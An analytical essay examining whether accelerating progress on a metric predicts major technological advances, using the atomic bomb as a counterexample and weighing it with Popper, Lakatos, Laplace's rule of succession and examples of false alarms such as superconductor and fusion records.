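After the discovery of fission, nuclear physics became more like aviation. The key quantity was the average number of further fissions each fission caused, and a chain reaction could sustain itself once that number reached one. Fermi's team built dozens of experimental assemblies before achieving a self-sustaining reaction in December 1942. Someone with access to the team's results could have tracked progress toward this known threshold, but the results were secret.

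### What the masses of atoms revealed

A critic of Korzekwa's post argued that forecasters should have looked at physics instead of trends. They could have worked out how powerful a nuclear weapon could be from the measured masses of uranium and the elements it splits into, but not from any trend in explosives.

When nuclei combine or split, the products can weigh slightly less than the original material, and Einstein's equation E = mc² gives the energy released by the missing mass. In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington pointed out that four hydrogen atoms, each with a mass of 1.008, could form one helium atom with a mass of 4. The total mass would fall from 4.032 to 4, a loss of about 0.8%. For a kilogram of hydrogen, that loss would release roughly 700 trillion joules, or about 150 million times the energy in a kilogram of TNT.

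Measurements of radium's heat had also given a rough idea of how much energy atoms could release. In 1919, about 25 years before the first atomic bomb, the engineer Charles Parsons estimated that radium held 2.5 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. The figure for uranium fission is about 17 million, so his estimate was within a factor of seven.

Meitner and Frisch made the same kind of calculation for uranium at Christmas 1938. The missing mass corresponded to about 200 million electron volts per nucleus, which matched their estimate of the energy with which the two fragments would fly apart. A chemical reaction releases only a few electron volts. Badash and colleagues note that physicists already knew atomic masses well enough to see that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy, but seem not to have considered that such a nucleus might split.

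The critic is therefore right about the size of the advance. Atomic masses were a much better guide than the explosives record to how powerful a nuclear weapon might be. But they could not be used to predict when one would arrive, because they were the same in 1925 as in 1945, or which reaction would work. Turning hydrogen into helium releases about nine times as much energy per kilogram as splitting uranium, but the first atomic bombs worked by splitting heavy nuclei.

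Physicists also drew opposite conclusions from the same data. Francis Aston, who measured many of the atomic masses, said in 1922 that the energy from turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium could drive a large liner across the Atlantic and back. Robert Millikan used Aston's results to argue that atomic energy was no danger. He reasoned that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up, and that they made up less than 1% of all matter.

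A forecast of a technological advance has to estimate both its size and its date. Atomic masses gave a good estimate of the size, and faster progress is supposed to help predict the date. The critic's objection shows that physical limits can matter more than past trends, but a forecaster who knew those limits would still have needed some sign that a way to reach them was close.

### Can a speed-up always be found somewhere?

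Another objection applies to looking at nuclear physics after explosives showed no speed-up: if faster progress in any field behind an advance can satisfy the claim, the claim rules out almost nothing. Almost every advance draws on several fields, and some field is nearly always speeding up. Suppose one field in five is accelerating at any given time and an invention has ten possible parent fields. If the fields are independent, the chance that at least one is accelerating is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

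The same critic pointed out that someone who wants to find a jump can also choose a metric that shows one. For example, he estimated that the first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the delay in sending a signal across the ocean more than ten-million-fold.

One reply is to count a precursor metric only if people had named it as important before the advance. Aircraft range passes this test, because anyone competing for the *Daily Mail* prize knew it was the main obstacle. Missile range passes too, since crossing an ocean was the purpose of an intercontinental missile. Steamship speed before the telegraph cable would fail unless someone had argued in the 1850s that faster ships were bringing a cable closer.

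Nuclear physics has several candidates:

| Possible precursor metric | Who named it before fission? | What did it show by 1938? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of accelerated particles | Accelerator builders | Rapid growth, but no measured speed-up |
| Energy released compared with energy used | Rutherford and Lawrence, among others | Still millions of times too low on Rutherford's 1936 figures |
| Neutrons released for each one absorbed | Szilard and Landau | No suitable reaction known |
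| Number of major discoveries | Nobody known | A speed-up with some windows |

Only one candidate clearly sped up, and nobody seems to have named it. The candidates that people did name gave little or no sign that a bomb was close. Under this rule, nuclear physics does not support the claim that faster progress came before the bomb, at least if the warning has to come before the discovery of fission.

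The historian Henry Adams is a partial exception. In an autobiography published in 1918, he measured the progress of Western civilization by its supply of energy. His graph rose faster and faster, and the discovery of radium made it steeper still. Adams worried about uncontrolled use of the new energy, so he connected an accelerating trend with the dangers of atomic power. But his curve was too broad to identify a weapon or a date, and it had been accelerating for centuries. The radium on his graph also represented energy that nobody could yet use.

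The rule works only if it requires a public statement from before the event. A forecaster could not have used Szilard's condition if Szilard kept it secret. And if private thoughts count, somebody will have named almost every metric. For example, John Dunning, whose group confirmed fission at Columbia University, wrote in his notebook in January 1939 that he had been considering a self-sustaining neutron reaction since 1932–35. Even with this requirement, people may name many metrics that lead nowhere, such as the energy of particles driven by lightning, which a Berlin physicist was promoting in 1933.

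Counting only signals that people named in advance also excludes useful signals that nobody recognized. This is reasonable when testing whether people could have predicted an advance, but less so when testing only whether progress usually speeds up beforehand, since progress can speed up without anyone noticing.

### Forecasting from earlier discoveries

Technology forecasters have long been interested in predicting breakthroughs as well as extending trends. Routledge (1972) lists a book on technological forecasting that included a chapter by Joseph Martino on the progress of technology and one by Lauren Doyle called "How to Plot a Breakthrough".

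May (2001), in *Science Forecasting*, argues that extending current trends cannot predict the effects of a revolution in basic science, but he thinks forecasters can still identify what turns a breakthrough into a workable technology. The atomic bomb fits this view well. Before 1939, the important question was whether a suitable reaction existed, and forecasters could not answer it by extending trends. Afterwards, they had specific questions to ask about neutrons, materials and money, and each answer made a bomb look more or less likely.

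May recommends that defence plans looking more than 15 to 20 years ahead allow for such revolutions. The bomb suggests that this threshold is too long, because a plan made in early 1938 and looking only eight years ahead would have missed it.

Another approach is to ask experts. In 1964 the research organization RAND used a method called Delphi to ask a panel which scientific breakthroughs were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. A panel on atomic energy in 1936 would probably have included Rutherford, Bohr and Einstein, who had all expressed doubts, and might have left out Szilard. Its average answer would have been a poor guide, although the disagreement among its members might have been informative.

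The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) says that existing methods generally cannot predict the most extreme outcomes. It advises forecasters to watch for developments that seem unlikely but would matter greatly, and the National Academies summary gives the American atomic bomb as an example of technological surprise. The physicist Isidor Rabi made much the same argument in 1939, when Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10% and Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

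## What does one counterexample do to the claim?

By the usual measure of an explosive's power, progress did not clearly speed up before 1945, so the atomic bomb appears to be a counterexample. One counterexample refutes the claim that progress always speeds up before a major advance, and makes the claim that it usually does somewhat less likely. It is not evidence about how often progress speeds up without a major advance following.

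### "Always" and "usually"

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, argues that observations can never prove a universal claim but can refute one. A single family of white ravens in the New York zoo would refute "all ravens are black".

Popper did not think that scientists should drop a theory over a few stray observations, because a result that nobody can reproduce may be an error. But this doesn't rule out counterexamples from history, even though nobody can run 1945 again. When J. H. Woodger asked how often an effect had to be reproduced, Popper answered that in some cases it didn't have to be. If the white ravens died before a doubter reached the zoo, the doubter could still question witnesses and read documents. Anyone who doubts that the bomb is a counterexample can check the dates and measured strengths of earlier explosives.

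A single counterexample doesn't refute a claim about frequency. Popper imagines a coin that supposedly lands on each side half the time but keeps landing on the same one. However long the run, it never strictly contradicts the estimate, because a fair coin has a small chance of producing it. In practice people would abandon the estimate anyway, but Popper concludes that they can do so only by deciding to treat very improbable results as ruled out.

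One miss doesn't rule out the claim that major advances usually follow a speed-up, because even a small sample would often include a miss if the claim were true. If 90% of major advances followed a speed-up, a random sample of five would include at least one miss about 41% of the time. If only half did, which is just too few for "usually", a random sample of 20 would contain 15 or more misses only about 2% of the time. Finding 15 misses in 20 would therefore be a good reason to give up the claim.

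### How far the bomb lowers the estimate

Suppose for the moment that Korzekwa's four examples, from the laser to the steamships, all fit the pattern. Suppose also that someone starts with no idea how often major advances follow a speed-up, so that every frequency from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. After *n* cases, of which *s* fit the pattern, that person's best estimate of the frequency is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

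This formula is known as Laplace's rule of succession. Starting with an even spread of frequencies has the same effect as having already seen one fit and one miss. Four fits out of four give 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. The bomb then changes the estimate as follows:

| Cases | Best estimate of the frequency | Chance that the frequency is above half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Four fits | 83% | 97% |
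| Four fits, with the bomb as a miss | 71% | 89% |
| Four fits, with the bomb as a fifth fit | 86% | 98% |

Counting the bomb as a miss lowers the estimate by 12 points, while counting it as a fit raises it by only two, because a fit was already expected. Someone who is 80% sure that the bomb was a miss can take a weighted average of the two resulting estimates, which is about 74%.

One counterexample rules out the claim that faster progress always predicts a major technological advance, but it is quite compatible with the claim that faster progress usually does. Suppose someone initially gave "always" a 50% chance and spread the other 50% evenly over all the frequencies. Four cases that fit the claim would have raised the chance of "always" to 83%, and nuclear weapons would then have reduced it to zero.

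The estimate for "usually" drops this far only because there are so few cases. If the first 40 cases had all fit the claim, one miss would lower the estimate from 98% to 95%.

### Why these numbers flatter the claim

The formula assumes that the cases were chosen without regard to their outcomes, but Korzekwa chose his four to illustrate the pattern. He could probably have found four fitting examples whether the true frequency was 90% or 30%, so they are little evidence for either. If we leave them out, the estimate starts at 50% and the bomb lowers it to 33%.

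An opponent could do the same thing in reverse by citing the bomb, the jet-powered car and the 1986 superconductor, which all followed long periods with little or no progress on the record. Three misses out of three would give an estimate of 20%.

Korzekwa's examples may not all fit the claim, either. Only the laser gives it even moderate support. If the other three provide no evidence either way, the laser alone gives an estimate of 67%, and adding the bomb lowers it back to 50%.

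Korzekwa also brought up the bomb while looking for exceptions, so it isn't a random case. If his test had been strict, his difficulty in finding a clear exception would be good evidence that exceptions are rare. But he partly counted the bomb as fitting the claim, although explosives had made only very modest progress before it. Few inventions would fail such a loose test, which may be why he had difficulty finding a clear exception.

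He also acknowledged that the research behind his sample strongly favoured advances with clear metrics. People are often already working hard to improve fields with clear metrics, so speed-ups may be more common in his sample than among major advances in general.

### What makes a counterexample clear

A counterexample is only as strong as the evidence that no speed-up came before the advance. The speed-up should be absent at every reasonable cutoff, so that changing the window can't rescue the claim. The data should be accurate enough that errors could not have hidden a speed-up. The metric should also be chosen before anyone sees the result, since some metric has nearly always stayed flat. Popper similarly wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that people must agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

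The bomb fails the test at nearly every cutoff. Of the windows tried earlier, only the ten-year ones give a ratio above 2, and only if we count hexanitrobenzene, a compound that perhaps nobody had made by 1945. Korzekwa wrote of "rapid or accelerating" progress, and progress just before the bomb was certainly not rapid, since growth never reached 1% a year in windows of ten years or more.

Supporters of Korzekwa's claim also have little reason to call the choice of metric unfair. AI Impacts chose power for a given weight after the event, but Korzekwa used almost the same metric when he wrote about the energy released per mass of conventional explosive.

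The data are the weakest point, because different tests of the same explosive can disagree by about 9%. With 48-year windows, the ratio would have reached 2 if the best explosive of 1942 had a relative effectiveness factor of 1.93. Hexanitrobenzene's published factor is 1.80, so the ratio could have reached 2 if that figure is about 7% too low. If the best explosive was instead HMX, at 1.70, the error would have to be about 13%, which is larger than the typical disagreement between tests. The bomb is therefore a probable miss for the claim, and a clear one if hexanitrobenzene is excluded.

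This is enough to defeat some versions of the claim but not others:

| Version of the claim | Effect of the bomb |
|---|---|
| Progress always speeds up on the metric that the advance transforms | Refuted if hexanitrobenzene does not count, and probably even if it does |
| Progress always speeds up on some metric that people had publicly named as important | Probably refuted |
| Progress always speeds up in some related field | Not refuted, but almost nothing could refute it |
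| Progress usually speeds up | Weakened |
| No major advance is near unless progress has sped up | Refuted for anyone watching explosives |
| A major advance is more likely after a speed-up | Almost unaffected |

One counterexample has little effect on the last version of the claim because a miss changes only the hit rate. In the invented example from earlier, acceleration preceded 15 of 20 major advances and the likelihood ratio was 5. One more miss makes that 15 of 21 and lowers the ratio to 4.8. If a field had a 5% chance of a major advance, seeing an acceleration would now raise that chance to 20% instead of 21%. Counting false alarms could change the answer much more.

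### Explaining the exception away

Korzekwa expected to narrow the class of major advances as he learned more, so we need to distinguish honest corrections from changes that only protect the claim.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians deal with this problem. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963), a teacher and students argue about the claim that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

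Mathematicians could respond by giving up the formula. They could also declare that a hollow cube was never a proper polyhedron, which Lakatos calls "monster-barring". Or they could accept it as a polyhedron but restrict the formula to solids without such features, which he calls "exception-barring".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that enough such exclusions would reduce the claim to a tautology, that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds. Exclusions can also remove too much. Excluding every solid with a tunnel would rule out a cube with a square hole drilled through it, which obeys the formula with its 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces.

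Claims about technology can go wrong in the same ways. "Progress speeds up before every major advance except nuclear weapons" avoids the counterexample but adds no prediction. An exception for "advances that arrive without warning" is worse, because nobody can tell which advances those are without first checking whether progress sped up. Excluding wartime projects would be a real restriction, but it would also exclude penicillin, one of the claim's own examples, if that advance dates from 1941.

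Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, distinguishes between explaining a counterexample in a way that adds content to a theory and merely reinterpreting the theory to cover less, such as by saying that all bodies obey Newton's laws "except for seventeen anomalous ones". He lets scientists leave exceptions unexplained as long as they keep treating them as genuine problems and each new version of the theory explains at least some of the old exceptions.

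One of his cases shows how a restriction can succeed. According to a nineteenth-century theory that began with William Prout, the atomic weight of every pure element was a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Jean Stas found that chlorine's was 35.5, which seemed to refute the theory. Around 1920, Francis Aston discovered that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with masses of about 35 and 37. Restricting the theory to one kind of atom at a time very nearly saved it. Unlike an exception for chlorine alone, this restriction also implied that other elements with fractional weights would be mixtures, and Aston found several that were.

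Narrowing the class of major advances is also legitimate if people can check the new condition without knowing whether progress sped up, and if the condition leads to new predictions about other cases. Popper adds that anyone who changes a definition must test the theory again as if it were new. The old examples would therefore not automatically count in favour of the narrower claim.

One possible restriction is that progress speeds up only before advances that rely on an existing principle. This would exclude the bomb, which used nuclear energy instead of chemical energy. People can check whether an advance relies on a new principle without looking at growth rates, and the restriction predicts that other such advances will also come without a speed-up. The jet-powered car fits that prediction, and so does the 1986 superconductor with ten-year windows. The laser fits with 15-year windows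 but not with 25-year ones.

These results are mildly encouraging, but all three cases were already familiar, so they are a weak test. The restriction would also exclude many of the inventions that made the original claim interesting.

In reply to a critic, Korzekwa insisted that nuclear weapons belong in the class and that people can see why they were unusual. He meant the urgency, secrecy and scarce material of the Manhattan Project. People can check for those conditions in other projects, and he used them to predict that if a state spent billions of dollars on an important new AI capability, even the first version might be advanced enough to be a major global risk.

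This explanation meets both requirements and helps to explain why the first atomic bomb was not a poor one, but it does not explain why conventional explosives had improved so little beforehand. If anything, Korzekwa's suggestion that wars increase interest in explosives makes that lack of progress more surprising.

The bomb therefore remains an unexplained exception to the speed-up pattern, but that alone is not a reason to discard the pattern. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they did not collectively give the theory up until Einstein's came along. However, they had good reason to keep Newton's theory because it had made successful predictions, such as the return of Halley's comet, and Korzekwa's pattern has no comparable record.

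### When a rare exception matters most

The estimate of 71% is an average over very different kinds of advance, while a forecaster usually cares about one in particular. Suppose the next advance would draw on a new source of energy and depend on a single unexpected discovery. It would resemble the bomb more than it would a faster ship or a better drug. If the bomb is the only similar case, there is one miss in one case, and the formula gives an estimate of 33%.

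That figure mostly reflects the starting assumption, since one case is very little evidence. But the higher figure isn't safe to use instead, because it comes mainly from cases that may differ in the ways that matter. People also have to judge which past advances the next one resembles by features they can observe beforehand, and they can't observe beforehand that it will come as a surprise.

Advances that come without an acceleration also tend to be the ones that past trends predict worst, because the same advance equals more years of progress when earlier progress was slow. Forecasters who wait for an acceleration therefore tend to get no warning when extending the trend would be most inaccurate.

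How much this matters depends on how much harm being unprepared would do. A government surprised by an enemy's atomic bomb might not get the chance to catch up, whereas a textile manufacturer surprised by a better cotton gin could buy one later.

In the invented example, a field with a 5% chance of a major advance in the next decade still has about a 1.5% chance after a decade without acceleration. If preparing would prevent all of the harm, it is worth doing when the harm would be more than about 66 times the cost. One more miss raises the chance to about 1.7% and lowers that threshold to about 58. The size of the possible harm matters far more than the extra miss. Rabi also pointed to the size of the harm when Fermi called a 10% chance remote.

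Governments cannot prepare for a breakthrough in every stalled field. They could start with those where a breakthrough would do the most damage, since the size of an advance is sometimes easier to estimate than its date, as it was for nuclear weapons.

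## Does faster progress distinguish the years before an advance from other years?

Korzekwa's "obvious and perhaps boring" explanation for the pattern is that progress on many metrics was speeding up anyway. He thinks technological progress accelerated from about 1700 until around 1950, and most of his cases come from that period. If so, progress also sped up before years without a major advance, and the pattern could be true without helping anyone predict one.

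### If progress was speeding up everywhere

Let L(t) be the natural logarithm of performance at time t. The acceleration ratio R is the average slope of L over a window of w years divided by its average slope over an earlier window of the same length. If L curves upward throughout, its slope is always rising, so R is above 1 at every date and for every window length. Acceleration then precedes 100% of major advances and 100% of control dates, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

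The size of R depends on how fast the growth rate rises. If the growth rate doubles every D years, each window has 2^(w/D) times as much growth as the one before it, so

R = 2^(w/D)

at every date. If the growth rate doubled every 50 years, R would always be 1.15 with ten-year windows and 1.41 with 25-year windows. A stricter cutoff wouldn't help, because every date would pass it or every date would fail.

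General acceleration can explain small speed-ups but not large ones. The laser's ratio was about 5 with 25-year windows. General acceleration would produce that ratio only if the growth rate doubled about every 11 years, which would raise it about ten-million-fold between 1700 and 1950. A field improving by 0.001% a year in 1700 would have been improving by thousands of percent a year by 1950. Something more specific must have happened to light sources in the 1930s and 1940s.

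General acceleration can also make a useless signal look useful. Grace found that most discontinuities came after 1800, although better records may be part of the reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acceleration precedes 60% of all dates in a fast era and 10% of all dates in a slow one, whether or not an advance follows. The likelihood ratio within each era is then 1. But if 19 out of 20 advances and only half of the control dates fall in the fast era, acceleration precedes 57.5% of advances and 35% of control dates overall, so the likelihood ratio appears to be about 1.6. The signal would only be identifying the fast era, which a forecaster could identify from the date alone.

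If Korzekwa's dates are right, the pattern should have faded after about 1950. The cases fit this fairly well, though there are too few of them for a strong test. The cotton gin, the Atlantic telegraph, the Haber process and penicillin all came before 1950, as did the burst of progress in light sources before the laser. The jet-powered car and the 1986 superconductor came later and followed long standstills. The atomic bomb doesn't fit, because explosives had hardly improved before it, even though it came near the end of the accelerating period.

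### How steady is ordinary progress?

Larger datasets show little sign of general acceleration over periods of a decade or two. Farmer and Lafond tested their model, in which costs fall at a constant underlying rate with random shocks, by making forecasts from many past dates using only the data available at each one. The errors shrank as the forecasts used more years of data, roughly as they would if the underlying rates were constant. If the rates had been changing quickly, older data would have made the forecasts less accurate. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless.

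If progress had generally been accelerating, these forecasts should also have been too pessimistic, but those for more than 11 years ahead were slightly too optimistic. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) likewise describes the improvement rate within each technology as "roughly time independent".

These findings don't rule out a slow acceleration over centuries. Many of Farmer and Lafond's series have only 15 or 20 data points. If a growth rate doubled every 50 years, it would rise only from 10% to 11.5% in a decade, which would be very hard to detect in such a short series. Farmer and Lafond also note that computing seems to have improved faster than exponentially over longer periods, so a constant rate may be a good approximation only for about 50 years or less.

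Farmer and Lafond's model can also be used to estimate roughly how often a false alarm would happen by chance. Suppose a technology's cost falls by 10% a year on average, with the random variation they found typical at that rate. If the shocks are independent, the cost will fall more than twice as fast in one decade as in the previous decade about 7% of the time, even though the underlying rate never changes. But Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tend to persist, so a good year often follows another good year. With the amount of persistence that best matched their forecast errors, the figure rises to about 13%.

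A cutoff of 2 would therefore produce a false alarm in roughly one ordinary decade in eight, even if nothing had really changed. A cutoff of 3 would reduce this to about one in twenty, but also exclude many of the speed-ups that came before real advances. A cutoff of 1, which counts any speed-up at all, would let through half of all ordinary decades. Since the hit rate can't exceed 100%, the likelihood ratio for that cutoff can't exceed 2. These calculations use costs, and records may behave differently because they can stand still for years and then jump.

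Electronic components provide a more direct test of whether recent progress predicts the next jump. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) uses about 1.74 million product listings to track capabilities such as memory speed. It counts an advance when the performance of roughly the best 1% of products rises by more than 26% from one observation to the next. Among the 29 capabilities it examines closely, 49 of the 63 bursts of progress lasted only one year. In the three-year periods that began with an advance, an average of 79% of the improvement came at the start, so most of the gain had usually happened by the time a burst was visible.

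They then tried to forecast advances in 204 capabilities from recent progress, the time since the last advance and the level already reached. The forecasts ranked a year with an advance above one without 54% of the time in 2009 and 62% of the time in 2016, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding twenty facts about products and manufacturers made the forecasts worse.

Advances happened in 262 of the 2,393 cases they scored, or about 11%. Their forecasts from past progress had a Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, of 0.0980. Predicting an 11% chance every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.0975. That would have required knowing the overall rate in advance, but the comparison suggests that past progress added very little.

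A 26% improvement in a component is much smaller than a major advance, so these results don't directly refute Korzekwa. But they make it less likely that faster progress is a general warning sign of jumps.

### Do records come in clusters?

Some evidence, however, suggests that recent progress predicts further progress in the short term. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examined 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in areas including superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks and Formula 1 racing. In all nine of its datasets, the longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next one was likely to take, so new records were more likely soon after a recent one. Over longer periods, the number of records was very hard to predict, because early bursts and stalls left some tasks far ahead of others.

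This is real predictive power, but it may apply only to small improvements. Yin and Wang explain the clusters with a model in which some attempts refine one part of the current best solution, and others start again from nothing. After n attempts in total and Q attempts since the last record, the chance of waiting at least w more attempts for a record is approximately

1/(1 + w/n) × 1/(1 + w/Q).

The left-hand factor is the chance that no fresh start sets a record during the wait, and the right-hand factor is the chance that no refinement does. Only the right-hand factor depends on how recent the last record was.

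Suppose there have been 1,000 attempts. The chance of a record in the next 50 is 84% if the last record came 10 attempts ago and 24% if it came 200 attempts ago. In both cases, the chance that a fresh start will set a record in those 50 attempts is just under 5%. In this model, a burst of records therefore strongly predicts further refinements but doesn't help predict a radical new approach.

Yin and Wang assumed this independence in their model, so the result doesn't prove that real breakthroughs behave the same way. But the model matches the clusters in their data, which shows that clusters can exist even when breakthroughs come without warning.

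They also measured time in attempts rather than years. A new record can attract more researchers, who make more attempts per year, so the clusters would look even tighter if time were measured in years. This probably happened with superconductivity after 1986.

### Other reasons for a speed-up

General acceleration has several rivals as an explanation for the pattern. They make different predictions about what happens before an advance, what happens at other times, and what a forecaster should watch:

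| Explanation | Before a major advance | At other times | Best thing to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| General acceleration | Progress speeds up | Progress speeds up just as much | Nothing in the field itself |
| A common cause, such as war or investment | Several related technologies improve together | They also improve together in wars and booms that bring no major advance | The war or the spending |
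| An old method runs out | Progress stalls, then lesser new methods appear | Many stalls end without a major advance | The stall and the search for alternatives |
| A rival threatens the old technology | The old technology improves after the rival appears | The old technology doesn't speed up | The rival |

War is the clearest example of a common cause. AI Impacts found six jumps of more than ten years in the record for the highest altitude reached by a man-made object. Three came from German weapons in the world wars: the Paris Gun, which fired shells to 42 kilometres in 1918, and V-2 rockets in 1942 and 1944. Grace suggests that a gun like the Paris Gun may have been possible for some time before anyone had a reason to build it. If so, the altitude record reflected demand as much as technology.

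Wars can also speed up progress by increasing production. Singh and colleagues cite research on military products in the Second World War, which found that growing production experience and a general trend over time contributed about equally to falling costs.

There is some evidence against investment as an explanation. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) argues that the level of effort is not important to how fast a field improves. In its model, the rate depends at least partly, and possibly largely, on technical facts, such as how strongly a product's components affect one another. But the model describes long-run rates, so it may not apply to a sudden wartime effort in which a government does several years' work in one.

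If a common cause produces both the faster progress and the advance, the faster progress tells people little when they can already see that cause, as in an open war. It would be more useful if the cause were secret government spending, because it might then be the only visible sign.

The idea that an old method runs out comes from Korzekwa's account of light sources. He points out that nobody would have needed the argon flash if arc lamps could have kept improving. On this explanation, the warning sign is the stall, and the speed-up is a late effect of it. The 1986 superconductor fits well, because its discoverers decided to look elsewhere after seeing that the record had stalled.

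But a stall alone is a poor warning of an advance, because stalls are common. Yin and Wang's results suggest that the longer a record has stood, the longer it will usually continue to stand, at least when improvements of any size count as records. A forecaster would need to distinguish stalls that lead people to try new methods from stalls that make them leave the field.

### The sailing ship effect

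An established technology may also improve because a rival threatens it. Historians call this the sailing ship effect, after the claim that sailing ships improved more in the fifty years after steamships appeared than in the previous three hundred. If this effect were common, it would explain why progress on an old metric often speeds up shortly before a new technology takes over.

Even sailing ships may not have shown the effect. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, reviewed the maritime evidence and found that merchant sailing ships modernized before steamships became effective competitors, not after. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two cases treated as model examples of the effect and found it in neither. He concluded that the effect is probably rare, if it happens at all.

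Ship speeds also suggest that sail was improving before steam became a threat. According to Quartz's *The speed of Europe's 18th-century sailing ships is revamping historians' view*, British ships became about 50% faster between 1750 and 1830, or roughly 0.5% a year. Dutch ships on the route to the East Indies were almost as slow in 1790 as in 1600. Britain industrialized earlier than the Netherlands, so this difference looks more like a result of wider industrial progress than a response to steam.

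Other researchers still defend a version of the idea. *Leader follower dynamics in real historical time* applies statistical models to shipping data and finds that steam and sail influenced each other in the later nineteenth century. *The “Sailing-ship Effect” as a Technological Principle* defines the effect more strictly, as improvements people intentionally seek because a competing technology is emerging. This definition usefully separates a response to a rival from progress that would have happened anyway.

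An old technology often reaches its best performance after its rival arrives. This is weak evidence that the rival sped up its progress, because the same thing would happen if the old technology kept improving at its usual rate. Showing an effect requires evidence that the rate rose because of the rival.

Even a real sailing ship effect would give a forecaster little warning, because the rival technology has to exist, or at least be credible, before anyone can respond to it. A forecaster could get the same warning earlier by watching the rival. The effect also can't explain progress before an advance that came as a surprise. The makers of conventional explosives could not have been responding to the atomic bomb, because almost none of them knew about it.

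### Accelerations that led nowhere

The record temperature for superconductors produced a large false alarm. At normal pressure, it rose from 23.2 kelvin at the end of 1983 to about 125 by 1988 and 133 in 1993. With ten-year windows, the acceleration ratio at the end of 1993 is 44. The ratio is so high partly because the earlier growth rate was very small, but growth had still risen from 0.4% to 17% a year. The normal-pressure record then did not change for more than a decade, and it eventually rose only 14%, to 151 kelvin. Hydrogen compounds under very high pressure passed 200 kelvin in 2015, so someone who counts those could call the signal 22 years early instead of false.

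Aircraft speed is a similar case. The official record for aircraft that take off under their own power was 606 miles per hour at the end of 1945, 822 at the end of 1955 and 2,070 at the end of 1965. The acceleration ratio is therefore 3. In 1976 an American SR-71 raised the record to 2,193, an improvement of 6% in 11 years, and that record stood for at least another 45 years. Whether this was a false alarm is debatable, because the supersonic airliner Concorde first flew in 1969. Concorde was much slower than the record, but anyone who counts it as a major advance could score the acceleration as a hit.

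Research on nuclear fusion shows that rapid progress can be a misleading signal of a major advance when the progress isn't accelerating. The fusion triple product is a hot gas's density multiplied by its temperature and the time it holds its heat, and it measures how close the gas is to sustaining fusion by itself. By commonly quoted figures, the best result in tokamaks, which hold the gas in a ring-shaped magnetic field, rose about 10,000-fold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, doubling roughly every two and a quarter years.

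The Japanese tokamak JT-60U set a record in 1996 that no other tokamak beat for at least 25 years, and no fusion power station followed in that time. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but it used a different method.

The oldest false alarm also lasted the longest. After the pyramid of Djoser, the record height for a structure rose from 62.5 to 146.5 metres in about a century, or about 0.85% a year, some 60 times the rate of the previous seven thousand years. Grace notes that people then built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, and nothing over 20% taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

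In all four cases, the fast progress came after a new method: ceramic superconductors, jet engines, the tokamak and building in stone on a huge scale. Progress tends to speed up after a major advance, so each advance can set off a signal that another is coming, which is a false alarm unless the second follows quickly. A forecaster could reduce false alarms by ignoring accelerations with an obvious recent cause, but that rule would also have excluded the acceleration between the two superconductors of 1986 and 1987.

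These examples show that false alarms happen, but not how often, because they are well known partly for the long standstills that followed. Estimating the rate would require choosing control dates without looking at what happened next.

### From a speed-up to a probability

The value of the signal also depends on how common advances are. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per trend per decade. It treats this as roughly an upper bound, because it mostly chose trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities.

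Imagine 10,000 decades of progress, each in a single trend. At a rate of 1%, a large discontinuity follows 100 of them and 9,900 are ordinary. Assume that acceleration precedes 80% of the discontinuities, which gives 80 correct warnings. The chance that an acceleration is a correct warning then depends on how many ordinary decades also contain one:

| Ordinary decades with an acceleration | False alarms | Correct warnings | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a discontinuity after an acceleration |
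|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (assumed) | 3,960 | 80 | 2 | 2% |
| 13% (chance alone, with a cutoff of 2) | 1,287 | 80 | 6 | 6% |
| 5% (assumed) | 495 | 80 | 16 | 14% |

The 80%, 40% and 5% are assumptions. The 13% comes from the earlier calculation for a technology that improves by 10% a year.

Reducing false alarms would improve the signal much more than raising the hit rate. Raising the hit rate from 80% to 100% would increase the chance in the bottom row only from 14% to 17%. For an acceleration to make a discontinuity more likely than not, false alarms would have to occur in fewer than about one in 124 ordinary decades. Chance variation alone would probably cause more false alarms than that with any cutoff low enough for most real advances to pass.

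The 1% starting point is also uncertain. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and averaged the rates. When it pooled all the years instead, it got about 0.02% a year, or 0.2% a decade, because a few trends include thousands of years with very poor data. An acceleration would raise a 0.2% chance to 0.4% with a likelihood ratio of 2 and to about 3% with a ratio of 16.

Major advances may be more common than these rates, because not every major advance is a discontinuity. But the assumed hit rate of 80% is probably too high for large discontinuities, which tend to follow slow progress.

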